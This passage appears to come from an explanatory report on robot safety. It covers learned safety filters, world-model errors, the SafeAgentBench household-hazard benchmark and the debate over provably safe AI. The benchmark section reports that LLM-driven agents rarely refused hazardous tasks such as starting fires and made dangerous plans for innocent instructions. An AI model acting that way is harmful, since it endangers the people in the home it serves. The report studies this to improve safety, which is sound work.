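The researchers also trained a controller on demonstrations of lifting the bag by the wrong end, with the opening secretly sealed. With an open bag, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which corresponds to a fall from 11 to 4 in 15 runs. The controller often lost about 85% of the sweets without the filter, but all but one of the spills with it were under 5%. The results show that a filter can reduce a kind of accident that nobody can describe in equations, but they are far from a guarantee, since more than a quarter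 of the runs with the filter still ended in a spill.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a successor, applies the method to walking. Its filters adjust the forward speed, sideways speed and turning of a Unitree G1 humanoid. In simulation, the robot had the fewest collisions with a filter that used both a camera and a laser scanner. Li fine-tuned the filters on recordings from the real robot before deploying them on it, with a blue bin as the obstacle. Li also describes later work that measures the world model's uncertainty so that a filter can recognise scenes unlike those in its training data.

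Calculating the unsafe set assumes that the world model is right. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Reachability analysis checks the plan against the model, so its conclusions depend on the soundness of a neural network that nobody can inspect line by line.

Errors in the world model can make the filter either too cautious or too permissive. The filter becomes more cautious when the training data leave out something the robot can do. In one test, researchers trained the world model on a car that never turned right, and the filter then classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. If the data instead leave out something that can happen in the robot's surroundings, the filter becomes more permissive. For example, if every recording shows a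 bag staying intact, the model won't predict that the bag will tear, and the filter may allow a movement that tears it.

The general form of the method also averages over the world model's predicted outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a state with value $1$ with probability 0.9 and a state with value $-1$ with probability 0.1. The average is $0.8$, so the filter allows the action despite a 10% chance that an accident becomes unavoidable. A sound model would have to account for the worst outcome. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could use the worst of several sampled outcomes, which would be more cautious but could still miss a rare bad outcome.

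### Robots run by general-purpose models

In late 2026, general-purpose learned models can do many household tasks, but not reliably. Figure's humanoids, for example, completed little more than half of their trials in unfamiliar homes. A robot that often fails at harmless tasks may still succeed at a dangerous one, so it also matters whether the robot recognises instructions it should refuse.

*SafeAgentBench*, by Yin, Pang and colleagues, tests this in simulated homes with 750 tasks, including ordinary chores and hazardous ones such as starting a fire or breaking things. In the 2025 results, even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Changing the agent's language model made little difference. The test predates the newest models, so its percentages may not apply to them. Language models also make dangerous plans for innocent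 instructions, as the planning test with the hidden danger counter showed.

Refusing bad instructions and avoiding dangerous plans are different abilities. A robot may refuse to set fire to a curtain but leave a towel on the burner when told to warm some soup. A separate check that compares the robot's actions, rather than the wording of the request, with explicit safety constraints can help with both, but it still needs a model that includes hazards such as a towel catching fire.

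### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers should prove that powerful AI systems are safe instead of relying on tests. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
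- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

This argument extends the case for trusting a robot's plan to AI in general, and it depends on the same premise about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much assurance they give. Trained simulators that nobody can interpret, like the one in the Skittles experiment, rank near the bottom. Models that human experts have audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics rank near the top.

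Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that we cannot build adequate models of the physical world. In his view, a proof can give guarantees only about a rough approximation of what a machine will do, and only for a short time. The threats that worry people most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are too complex to model in the necessary detail. Even with perfect knowledge of physical laws, a proof needs the initial conditions, and nobody can measure them completely. A proof about a physical machine is also hard to verify from a distance, because somebody has to inspect the machine to confirm it is the one the proof describes.

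The point about initial conditions is the hardest to answer for a household robot. A model derived from the laws of physics could correctly predict how hot oil spreads, but it would not include the toddler standing behind the door. A better theorem prover doesn't help, because it improves the verifier, not the world model.

Defenders of the approach reply that it does not require a model of everything. The Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched at the British research agency ARIA in 2024, aimed at particular applications, such as balancing an electricity grid. In a narrow domain, experts can list what may happen and allow generous margins for what they cannot measure. The model only has to include the actual outcome among the possibilities it covers, without predicting it exactly.

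Some of the robots in earlier sections support this reply. The checks for automated cars rely only on how fast a car can accelerate or brake, not on predictions of what a driver will do. The guarantee for the Unitree G1's arm assumes that the hand's error stays within one centimetre, which engineers can measure and monitor. Both assumptions about the physical world are simple enough to test. Dickson's objection is stronger for the bag of Skittles, where nobody has found a short list of measurable assumptions that would make the learned world model sound.

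The reply also depends on keeping the domain narrow. A factory can fence off a robot and cut the power when somebody opens the gate, so a model without people in it stays true while the robot is moving. This isn't possible in a family's kitchen, where the robot has to work among the people who use it.
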